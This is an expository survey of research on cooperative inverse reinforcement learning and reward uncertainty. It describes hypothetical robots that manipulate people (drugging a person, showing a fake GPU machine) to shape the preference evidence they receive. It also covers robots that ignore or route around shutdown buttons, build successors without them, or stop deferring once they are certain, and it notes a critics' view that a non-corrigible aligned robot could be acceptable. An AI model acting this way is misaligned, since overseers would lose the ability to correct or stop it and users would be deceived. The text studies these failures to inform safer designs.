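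The remaining motive can still be harmful. For example, Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about her preferences. They also warn that direct learning depends heavily on the prior and on the likelihood function, which states how probable the data are given the user's preferences. Because the robot never observes the true reward, it cannot learn this function from experience within the model, so the designers have to supply it. The Boltzmann rule that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest describes a person pursuing her goals, but tampered data need not follow it. In the gridworld, a direct learner ignores a data source that it knows is untrustworthy, but the robot in the sunlit study lacks this knowledge.

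The last design in the table does not need a likelihood function, but the agent must be able to predict what would have happened under the safe policy. Everitt and Hutter add that this policy has to produce relevant data, because the agent cannot make its own queries. If the safe policy would never take the agent near the study, the agent must rely on data from elsewhere, which may not be informative enough.

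### Armstrong's argument and the replies

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that CIRL does create a motive for manipulation. In his view, any agent whose goal depends on what it learns will try to learn that the goal is something easy. A robot that models people as perfectly rational, and can predict and influence what they do, could force a person to confirm, in words or actions, that she wants whatever is easiest to maximise. In the discussion below the post, he gave the example of a person who asks for more heroin after someone forces it on her. A robot that considers her rational concludes that she likes it.

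Paul Christiano replied that he could not construct a Bayesian agent that would behave this way. In the usual approach, the person's values are fixed before the robot acts, and they affect what she says. If the robot understands that the drug made her ask for more, it will not take her request as evidence of her values. If it doesn't understand this, it has no reason to expect the drug to change her answer, so it will not drug her to get that answer. He agreed that specifying how observations relate to preferences is very difficult.

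Jessica Taylor put numbers on the example. The robot gives a 40 percent probability to her liking heroin, in which case the drug is worth 5 to her, and 60 percent to her disliking it, in which case it is worth −5. No heroin is worth 0. The robot assumes that she reports her preference correctly 80 percent of the time, whether or not she has had the drug. Giving it to her has an expected value of

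0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1

and her answer would be equally informative without it, so the robot does not give it.

Taylor could reproduce the manipulation only by giving the robot two conflicting models. One predicts correctly that she will say she likes heroin once she has had it. The other, which the robot uses to interpret her answer, still assumes that she is right 80 percent of the time. After she says that she likes it, the robot's probability that this is true is

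(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73

At this probability, heroin seems worth about 2.3, so the robot gives it to her. Taylor thought this design looked strange and knew of nobody who had recommended it.

Armstrong answered that he was instead imagining a robot that considers her perfectly rational but attributes a conditional preference to her: she likes heroin if someone has forced it on her. A follow-up post, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, formalizes this. The robot's first action can be manipulative, such as drugging the person or exposing her to propaganda. If it is, she behaves as if her preferences were θ′, and otherwise she acts on her real preferences θ. The robot can explain both behaviors with a compound preference θ″, which means "θ′ after manipulation and θ without it".

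Since θ″ is fixed in advance, the robot is only updating its beliefs in the ordinary way. But it is wrong about her, and it will manipulate her if θ′ is easier to satisfy. If it can earn 1 under θ and 10 under θ′, it takes the manipulative action. If its prior multiplied all rewards under θ′ by 0.05, it would expect only 0.5 from manipulating her and would leave her alone. Her behaviour cannot show which scale is right, because multiplying all of her rewards by the same positive number changes none of her choices.

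One commenter suggested that CIRL may not be able to represent manipulation at all. In the game, both players see the whole state of the world, but manipulation changes the person's state of mind, which the robot cannot see. Another commenter asked whether the flaw was a deal breaker, since no AI can be expected to work out what a confused person wants. Someone replied that it was a fundamental problem.

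Christiano and Taylor seem to be right that a robot with one consistent model gains nothing from making the person say something false. But the conditional preference shows that a wrong model of her can lead to the same behaviour without that motive. The robot gives her heroin because it expects her to benefit.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) later defined what it means for an agent to steer its own learning. They describe a learning process ρ by the probability P(R | h, ρ) it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent also has a prior ξ over possible environments μ.

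A process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η, which assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

with the sum taken over all environments μ. The right reward function is then a fact about the environment, and the agent can only find out which environment it is in. A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn is the same for every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

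In the running example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward function. The classification depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

| The child's expectation | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
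|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with either answer equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is independently random | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

With independent answers, the parents may disagree. The career then depends on whom the child asks, so no fact about the environment determines it.

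A riggable process can make an agent act against every reward function it might learn. In the last row of the table, suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the reward of 1 from asking the father. Yet asking the father would be better by 1 whichever career was right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions makes an agent act this way.

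An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in chess, and the agent is normally rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The reward is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

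Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a gridworld version of the career example, with 1,000 training runs for each set-up. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They compared the standard agent with one that pursued the career its mother would have named. When the mother was certain to say banker and the father doctor, the standard agent walked to the mother to ask her, although it could already predict her answer, and earned 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents were certain to say doctor, it avoided asking and went for the banker's money. Its expected reward was 4.9, but it earned −0.1 under the doctor reward function. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was nearer, and earned 2.45 on average, compared with 5.0 for the other agent. The other agent did better partly because the experiment defined the mother's answer as correct.

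Standard CIRL passes both tests. The game draws θ before the robot acts, so the description of the environment can include θ. The rule η gives each environment the reward function that belongs to its θ, and Bayes' rule produces the sum in the definition. For example, the household robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for the kitchen. It expects one observation to move that probability to 0.88 or 0.12 with equal chance, which averages 0.5. If it knows that a blinded camera always registers the same action, it expects to stay at 0.5 in the sunlit study, so its choice of vantage point does not change the average.

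But the robot calculates this average from its own prior. If it doesn't know about the sun, it still expects an average of 0.5 in the study, but every observation there actually lowers its probability for the kitchen. It can't plan to exploit or guard against an error it doesn't foresee. A CIRL robot can therefore be uninfluenceable by definition and still be as wrong as the robot in the two-state example.

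CIRL also loses the property if the robot's actions can change θ, or if an implementation uses separate models to predict the person's answers and to interpret them. In Taylor's example, a robot with two such models expects to end up assigning a probability of 0.73 to the person liking heroin if it gives her the drug. It expects to end up at 0.14 if it withholds the drug and predicts that she would then say she dislikes heroin. Its learning process is therefore riggable. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it is running is almost certain to be riggable, so designers may have to choose between this protection and being able to correct the process later.

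### When a helpful assistant hides information

In the original CIRL game, both players see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of it. The robot, which they call the assistant, can then affect what the human sees. Because her actions depend on what she sees, this also affects the evidence she gives the robot.

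An action interferes with observations if some other action has the same effect on the world and on immediate reward, but gives the human strictly more information about the state. One observation is more informative than another if she could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, for example by deleting parts of the first.

Emmons and colleagues show that even an assistant that shares the human's goals sometimes has to do this. In one example, a person wants to install CUDA, software for running computations on graphics processors, and sees a list of available versions. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, and it can communicate with her only by hiding items on the list. If two of six versions are compatible, she has a one in three chance of choosing one of them from the full list, but she always succeeds if the assistant hides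 the other four.

The assistant interferes here because it knows something that it cannot tell her. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send her unlimited messages without losing reward. In another example, an installation succeeds half of the time, and neither player can see the result because logging is off. Running an experiment afterwards gives a reward of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, which gives 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the optimal assistant reveals errors.

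Hiding versions can also give her information if she knows the assistant's policy. If it hides exactly the incompatible ones, she can infer that every version still listed is compatible, which she could not tell from the full list. When interference is measured over whole policies in this way, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes.

A second reason for interference, to learn more about the person's preferences, is closer to the corruption of evidence. Suppose she chooses between two computers on a cluster and cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs). Both available computers are CPU machines, so her choice would reveal only a weak preference between brands. If the assistant makes one of them look like a GPU machine, her choice reveals the preference it needs for later decisions. The assistant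 gives her false information to get true information from her, which is consistent with its motive in CIRL to make evidence more informative. It doesn't need to do this if the two can communicate freely. She could also use her choice between the CPU machines as a code for her GPU preference, but Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible for people.

Human error is a third reason. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual tells her which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. Emmons and colleagues model her as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. With the summary, she compares an expected 4 with 0, chooses correctly 98 percent of the time and gets about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly only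 73 percent of the time when the better setting is worth 1, which lowers her average to about 3.86. She therefore does slightly better with the summary, although it contains less information.

In a simulated game, a person chose among products whose value was the sum of one number that only she could see and another that only the assistant could see. The assistant could hide products to steer her away from bad ones, but this also hid her own information about them. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to interfere.

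Interference therefore doesn't prove that an assistant has the wrong goals. Emmons and colleagues also avoid the word "deception", because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, even if she is less certain than she could have been. But someone who doesn't know the policy may take the cluster's display at face value and believe that she has chosen or turned down a GPU machine that was never there.

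## Errors in the written reward, the prior or the model of the human

A robot with no motive to corrupt its evidence can still learn the wrong reward if the person it learns from is mistaken, or if its designers gave it a wrong prior or a wrong model of how she chooses. Taking a majority vote over evidence from many places does little to correct such errors, because someone who wrongly believes that the study is cold will avoid it from every room.

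Suppose the robot judges the study from nine rooms, each with an independent 10 percent chance of giving the wrong answer. The majority is then wrong about once in 1,100 cases. Now suppose instead that the rooms add no errors of their own, but the person has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about the study. The majority is then wrong in 10 percent of cases, however many rooms the robot uses.

Everitt and colleagues, who leave human error out of their theorems on decoupled feedback, suggest another method for it. A quantilising robot explores every state and then chooses at random among those with an observed reward of at least δ, instead of going to the highest. This method works with ordinary feedback, where the source of the corruption makes no difference. A false belief about the study then corrupts only one state, the study itself. Suppose that at most q of |S| states are corrupt, that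 good states are common, and that the robot can stay wherever it likes. With δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), its average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

This is about 0.06 if the person misjudges one state in a thousand, but 0.40 if she misjudges one in twenty. The robot never learns which states she misjudges, and only avoids relying entirely on any single state. To correct a shared error, it needs an accurate account of how the error arose.

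### A written reward as evidence

The most favourable case is one where the designer forgot something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she leaves it out of the reward. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

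The method assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(· | w̃, M̃)])

Here w̃ is the weights Alice wrote, w\* is the weights she really wants, and M̃ is the training environment. The vector φ(ξ) lists the features of a path ξ, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and π gives the paths she expects the robot to take under w̃. β sets how good a designer she is. The robot applies Bayes' rule to get a belief about w\*. Computing this belief exactly is usually infeasible because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward she might have written. One approximation samples some of those rewards, and another runs ordinary IRL as if she had demonstrated the behaviour her reward produces in training.

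Suppose the robot's prior gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. Alice's written reward gives lava a weight of 0, but any other weight would have produced the same behaviour on maps without lava. The likelihood is therefore the same for all three weights, and the robot's belief about lava doesn't change. It now has to choose between a short route across two squares of lava and a detour that reduces its reward by 1. If it maximises expected reward, it uses the average lava weight of 0 and drives through the lava, as the literal robot does. If it plans for the worst weight it considers possible, it expects −20 from the lava and −1 from the detour, so it takes the detour. The robot can infer where Alice's reward is uninformative, but it has to be risk-averse to act on this.

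Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the combination in a gridworld called Lavaland, counting how often a robot touched lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. In two easier versions, the robot had ready-made terrain features. One version simply added lava. In the other, two sensors gave matching readings for all the training terrain but not for lava, which one read as grass and the other as the target.

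The two harder versions had no lava feature. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the experimenters fitted this reward directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. In the other, they applied it to the output of a classifier whose only classes were dirt, grass and target.

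The robot that used inverse reward design avoided lava much better than the literal robot. Both had far more trouble with the classifier, which was fairly likely to misclassify at least one lava square as the target.

The method has limits that matter for CIRL as well. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold. The worst case has to be defined relative to a reference point, because rewards are only meaningful in comparison, and a poorly chosen reference point can make the robot always prefer one arbitrary option. Most importantly, the prior must give some weight to a reward function close to the true one. The experiments used rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would express what Alice wants, so the robot could not infer it.

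The likelihood also assumes that Alice was roughly right about the terrain she considered. If she prefers dirt because she doesn't know that it ruins the robot's wheels, her reward leads to bad behaviour in training too, and the robot treats her preference for dirt as sound evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors to future work.

### What an off switch is worth to an uncertain robot

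If the robot learns the wrong reward, the person may still be able to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would let her do so. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. The act is worth U to both of them, and being off is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it.

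Suppose the robot thinks the act is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the act if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The second column of figures shows what happens if the designers' prior wrongly excludes the bad case.

| Robot's choice | Expected value with the correct prior | Expected value with the bad case excluded |
|---|---|---|
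| Act at once | 0.2 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0.6 | 1 |

With the correct prior, the robot gains 0.4 by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain over the next best choice is always

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}

which is min{0.6, 0.4} in this case. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that both good and bad outcomes are possible. With the bad case excluded, Δ is 0. The robot has no reason to wait, and any small cost of waiting is enough to make it act. The act is still bad 40 percent of the time, so the person gets 0.2 on average when she could have had 0.6.

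She may also make mistakes. Let p be the robot's probability that the act is good, at least 0.5, and let r be the probability that she decides correctly. With outcomes of +1 and −1, waiting is worth r + p − 1 and acting is worth 2p − 1, so the robot defers to her only if it considers her more reliable than its own guess (r > p). A robot with p = 0.6 defers to someone who is right 90 percent of the time. If a wrong prior raises p to 0.95, the robot acts without waiting for her, because it calculates a value of 0.90 for acting and 0.85 for waiting. The true values are 0.2 for acting and 0.5 for waiting.

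Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the act go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and her decision depends strongly on U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. They say, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise warns that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain about what an irrational person wants.

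Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't solve this problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is too uncertain waits for permission but can't identify a useful action to propose, and the loss in value grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The result also depends on the game lasting one round and on there being no penalty for asking. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, a robot with p = 0.95 acts without asking even a perfectly rational person, because her answer would gain it only 0.05. Over many rounds, a robot that hears "switch off" after its first proposal may stay on, because it can still gain something by proposing another plan. Giving her a separate "wait" response solves this problem, since the robot can then take "switch off" to mean that no other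 plan is worth trying. These failures are milder than the one caused by a wrong prior, because a robot that stays on to make another proposal has still dropped the plan she rejected.

### When the reward function itself contains a mistake

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's belief is correct given its evidence. Carey examined what happens if a programming error makes that belief incorrect. In his basic game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action. In one game out of ten, a sign error in the robot's reward function makes the risky action's value 2 + 52θ, and the robot doesn't know that this error is possible.

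A robot with this error takes the risky course whatever θ is, since it expects at least 2. No recommendation can change this choice, because recommendations only inform the robot about θ, and its error is about what θ implies. The error and θ = 1 coincide in 5 percent of games, and the loss of 50 in those games lowers the average by 2.5. Even if the human earned the maximum of 2 in every other game, her average would be −0.6.

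Carey then adds a shutdown button and tries several ways of making the robot respect it. In all but the first row of this table, the robot has to obey any shutdown order it receives.

| Arrangement | What the faulty robot does | Can the human earn a positive average? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | No |
| It cannot avoid the button | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
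| It can go round the button | Goes round it | No |
| It gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a sound robot | No, exactly 0 |
| It gets the reward it expected from carrying on, and going round the button costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| It gets the reward it expected from carrying on, and going round the button pays a little | Goes round it | No |

In the second row, she recommends the safe course and then orders a shutdown. A sound robot has good reason to take the safe course and gets a reward of 1, while a faulty one ignores the recommendation but obeys the order and gets 0. The last two rows use utility indifference, which aims to make the robot neither seek nor avoid shutdown. Whether it works here depends on whether the detour slightly lowers or raises the robot's reward, and Carey notes that a robot could well benefit from using the button's parts for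 something else.

Carey compares these results with four conditions that Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for a corrigible system, meaning one that accepts correction. It should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to press the button itself, and create other agents only if they obey shutdown orders too. Across the games, the system violates each condition at least once. Bypassing the button can also represent building a successor without one, which violates the fourth condition.

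The numbers are illustrative. With the same payoffs, the average for the game without a button would be positive if sign errors occurred in fewer than about 6 percent of games. Carey's main point, which doesn't depend on the exact figures, is that a shutdown button is meant for cases in which other precautions have failed, so it should work even when the prior or the reward function contains errors.

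Checking the robot's model against the person's behaviour helps with some errors. Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a robot should follow orders for a fixed number of steps and then test whether its model predicts those orders. If it doesn't, the robot defers from then on. Carey describes an error that passes this test. The robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always carries out the bad one. The person keeps choosing the good action, but the robot records only the shared label, so its predictions are perfect. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never do it. This error, too, is the same in every state, so the robot cannot detect it by observing from a different state.

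Carey suggests a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, which his last game shows is difficult to achieve. He thinks CIRL can describe such systems, but he does not construct one.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

A robot might try to learn the person's biases along with her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all her rationality and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every π and every R, there is a planner p such that (p,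 R) is compatible with π. The proof uses the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

The robot in this setting already knows exactly what she will do in every state, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. At least three strange explanations always fit:

- She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and her reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else.
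- She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and her reward is −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else.
- She behaves as she does regardless of reward, and values nothing.

A robot that believed the first explanation would help her carry on as before. If it believed the second, it would try to stop her from doing anything she does. Under the third, nothing the robot did would matter. Armstrong and Mindermann treat her policy as a corrupted version of the best one and apply the No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues. They conclude that no robot can rule out a regret of at least half the maximum.

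Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any compatible pair yields her policy in one simple step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three strange explanations are nearly that simple, because a short program can build each one from her policy. A realistic account, which describes her preferences and biases separately, is probably longer. If it is 20 bits longer than a strange one and each extra bit halves the prior probability, it starts out about a million times less likely. No observation can change that ratio, because both accounts predict the same behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the realistic account also gives another account of about the same length, in which she wants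 the opposite of what she really wants.

This second result is less rigorous than the first. Program length depends on the programming language, and the realistic account would be the shortest in a language contrived to make it so. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue only that the result holds for "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily.

They conclude that the robot needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake and cannot be learned from observation. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Such an assumption helps the robot with human error in the same way that a safe state helps it with sensory error. For example, if the designers assume that people judge a room's temperature correctly after an hour in it, the robot can use those judgements to discover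 that the person is wrong about the study when she decides from the hall not to enter it.

### How wrong the model of the human may be

The model of the human that designers choose will in practice be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors do no harm. Let f be the model the robot uses, a function from reward functions to behaviour, and let g describe how the person really behaves. If the person's true reward function is R\*, then with unlimited data the robot settles on some R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if R_H is always equivalent to R\*. "Equivalent" can mean that both reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

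Their central lemma applies to any f that would learn an equivalent reward function if it were correct. Such a model is robust to g exactly when

g = f ∘ t

for some transformation t that turns every reward function into an equivalent one, with f ∘ t different from f. This means that the person must behave just as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward function. They also prove which transformations keep the ranking of all policies. There are three, which can occur in any combination:

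- multiplying all rewards by a positive constant
- potential shaping
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward

The lemma shows that one common error is harmless. Suppose the robot uses the Boltzmann model with β = 2, but the person is more erratic, with β = 1. She behaves exactly like someone with β = 2 whose rewards are half as large. Halving the rewards doesn't change their ranking, so the robot still learns what she prefers.

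A consistent bias can make the robot learn the wrong preference. Suppose the study is worth 1 to her and the kitchen 0.5, but out of habit she chooses as if the kitchen were worth 1.5. With β = 2, she goes to the kitchen 73 percent of the time. The robot's model fits this perfectly if the kitchen is worth 0.5 more than the study, so the robot concludes that she prefers the kitchen. The bias acts like adding 1 to the reward of a single room, which is not one of the permitted transformations. More data makes the robot more certain of its mistake, even though it predicts her behaviour very well.

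If the robot assumes the wrong discount factor, its error is small for nearby rewards and large for distant ones. Suppose the person discounts at γ = 0.9 per step and the robot assumes 0.95. If she is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a later reward one step away, the later reward must be 1.11, but the robot infers 1.05. If the later reward is forty steps away, it must be about 68, but the robot infers about 8.

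Skalse and Abate's definition excludes behaviour that is impossible under the model. Suppose the person values a reward d days away at 1/(1 + d) of its size. She prefers 1 today to 1.5 tomorrow, which seems worth only 0.75, but she prefers 1.5 in eleven days to 1 in ten. No fixed discount factor can explain both choices, since the first requires a factor below 2/3 and the second a factor above it. A robot that assumes perfect planning with a fixed discount factor can notice that its model is wrong. It still can't tell which choice reflects what she wants, so it needs a normative assumption here as well.

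The lemma gives a yes-or-no answer for each pair of models and does not measure how much reward the robot loses. A learned reward function fails the strict test whether it misranks two almost equally good policies or reverses the whole ranking. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* treats the size of the loss as the decisive question. IRL may be a workable way to learn preferences if the error in the learned reward stays roughly in proportion to the error in the model, but researchers should probably abandon it if slight errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward. The answer matters for CIRL because a CIRL robot infers preferences in the same way.

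The negative and positive results assume different amounts of prior knowledge about the person. Armstrong and Mindermann allow her to have any planner at all, which leaves every reward function possible. In inverse reward design and the case of the harmless error in β, the robot starts with a nearly correct model of how she makes mistakes, so it can learn well from imperfect evidence. Real designers are somewhere in between, because psychologists know enough human biases that designers don't have to consider every planner, but designers can't list every bias. The danger is greatest when the robot's model can explain a bias as a preference, as in the kitchen example, because no failed prediction then reveals the error.

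### A robot that has learned all it can

A robot that is uncertain about the reward defers because it expects to learn something from the person's response, so it loses this reason to defer once it has learned all it can. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference, and many consider it a serious objection to relying on reward uncertainty for safety. A capable robot may stop deferring even before it has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide whether to act.

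The robot may stop deferring while it is still far from certain, because its deference depends on how much more it expects to learn. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to an act being good and expects no further evidence to change that, it acts as if the matter were settled.

Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that a robot with a sound prior and a sound model of the human will have learned the right reward by then, so it will refuse to shut down only if shutting down really would be worse for her. In a standard example of the problem, a robot chooses among three utility functions, none of which is the human's. Defenders attribute this robot's refusal to defer to its bad prior, which would also spoil many other approaches.

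Critics agree with much of this, but they want robots to accept correction because they doubt that anyone can write down a prior and a human model that lead to the right reward in the limit. If deference lasts only as long as the robot has something to learn, it cannot make up for errors in the prior or the human model. Some critics add that a robot that had learned the right reward would be acceptable even if it resisted shutdown, since it would be aligned though not corrigible.

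In the off-switch example, overruling the person does her much more harm if the robot's model is wrong than good if it is right. Suppose the robot has finished learning and believes with probability 0.99 that an act is good, while the person judges such acts correctly 95 percent of the time. If the robot's belief is sound, overruling her is worth 0.98 and deferring 0.94, so overruling gains her 0.04. If its model is wrong and the act is bad with probability 0.99, overruling her is worth −0.98 and deferring −0.04, so overruling loses her 0.94. A designer who thinks the model has more than about a 4 percent chance of being wrong in this way should therefore prefer a robot that always defers.

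Whether the loss lasts depends on how the robot interprets her objections. If it treats each press of the switch as a separate judgement that is right 95 percent of the time, one press lowers its probability that the act is good from 0.99 to 0.84, and a second lowers it to about 0.21, so it stops. If it instead attributes all her presses to one fixed misunderstanding, it learns nothing new from the second. If its prior ruled out the true reward, the error would be permanent.

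Reward uncertainty may still be useful for a limited time. Some of its defenders argue that the robot will keep learning for a long time, and that research on human judgement could keep improving its model in the meantime. Designers can also inspect what the robot has learned before they deploy it. These measures help only if someone notices the error and can still correct it, so designers still need a shutdown mechanism that works when the robot is certain and wrong.

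## Experiments with corrupted and decoupled feedback

Most experiments on corrupted feedback use reinforcement learners that receive a numerical reward, whereas a CIRL robot learns by watching a person. These experiments are relevant to CIRL only where a CIRL robot could be affected by the same error or use the same remedy.

### Choosing at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues tested the quantilising agent described earlier, which settles in a randomly chosen state with an observed reward of at least δ.

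Randomness helps because an agent that always seeks one observed value loses everything if a corrupt state shows that value. If corruption affected states at random, regardless of the agent's preferences, randomising would not help. But in the shower and boat race examples, the corrupt state was the one the agent most preferred.

The agent's regret bound comes from a short calculation. Suppose that at most q of the |S| states are corrupt, and that these are worth nothing. If good states are common, at least (1 − δ)|S| states reach the threshold. The agent then picks a corrupt one with a probability of at most q/((1 − δ)|S|), and any other pick is worth at least δ. Its average true reward per step is therefore at least

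δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|))

A higher threshold δ improves the uncorrupted states the agent can pick from but leaves fewer of them. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives the bound stated earlier, 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

The calculation also explains the regret of about 0.06 when 0.1 percent of states are corrupt. With 2 corrupt states out of 2,000, the threshold is about 0.97, and at least 63 states reach it. The agent has about a 3 percent chance of picking a corrupt state, and loses about another 3 percent by accepting a state slightly below the best.

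The experiments used a gridworld with 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. This table gives the average true reward per step:

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, with 10 percent random actions | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
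| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The Q-learner spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. It observed a reward of about 0.92 per step in all three worlds, so its own data contained no sign of a problem.

With four goal tiles, a random choice among the five tiles that looked good would earn 0.72 on average, and the quantilising agents came close. With one goal tile, an even choice between it and the corrupt tile would earn 0.45, but all three quantilising agents earned less. The worst of them used δ = 0.8, the value the formula recommends for one corrupt state in 25. The formula assumes that good states are common, whereas 23 of the 25 tiles in this world were worth only 0.1. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that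 picks one tile and stays there has either a good run or a very bad one.

The softmax agent also randomises, but over actions. If nine doors lead to a corrupt room and one leads to a sound room, an agent that chooses among doors will mostly end up in the corrupt room. A quantilising agent chooses among rooms, so it picks each room half the time.

None of these agents learned from a person. A CIRL robot could quantilise over the values it infers, and Everitt and colleagues suggest studying such combinations. But this would help only if many rooms seemed about equally good. In the two-state example, the robot expects 0.9 from the study and 0.1 from the kitchen. With a threshold of 0.5, only the study qualifies, so the robot still keeps the person there.

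### Finding states that stand out

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, try to identify the corrupt states instead. They assume that true rewards vary smoothly, meaning that the rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. They also assume that corrupt states break this rule more than uncorrupted ones do. The designers must supply the distance measure.

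The algorithm ranks the states from worst to best by how many other states each one conflicts with, or by the total size of those conflicts. It goes down the list and marks each state as corrupt until it reaches one that has no conflict with any unmarked state. It then gives each marked state the lowest reward that the smoothness rule allows.

In one of the test worlds, a corner tile shows a reward of 11 while the tiles next to it show 6 and 7. Neighbouring tiles are one step apart, so their rewards should differ by at most 1. The algorithm marks the corner and lowers its reward to the true value, 6.

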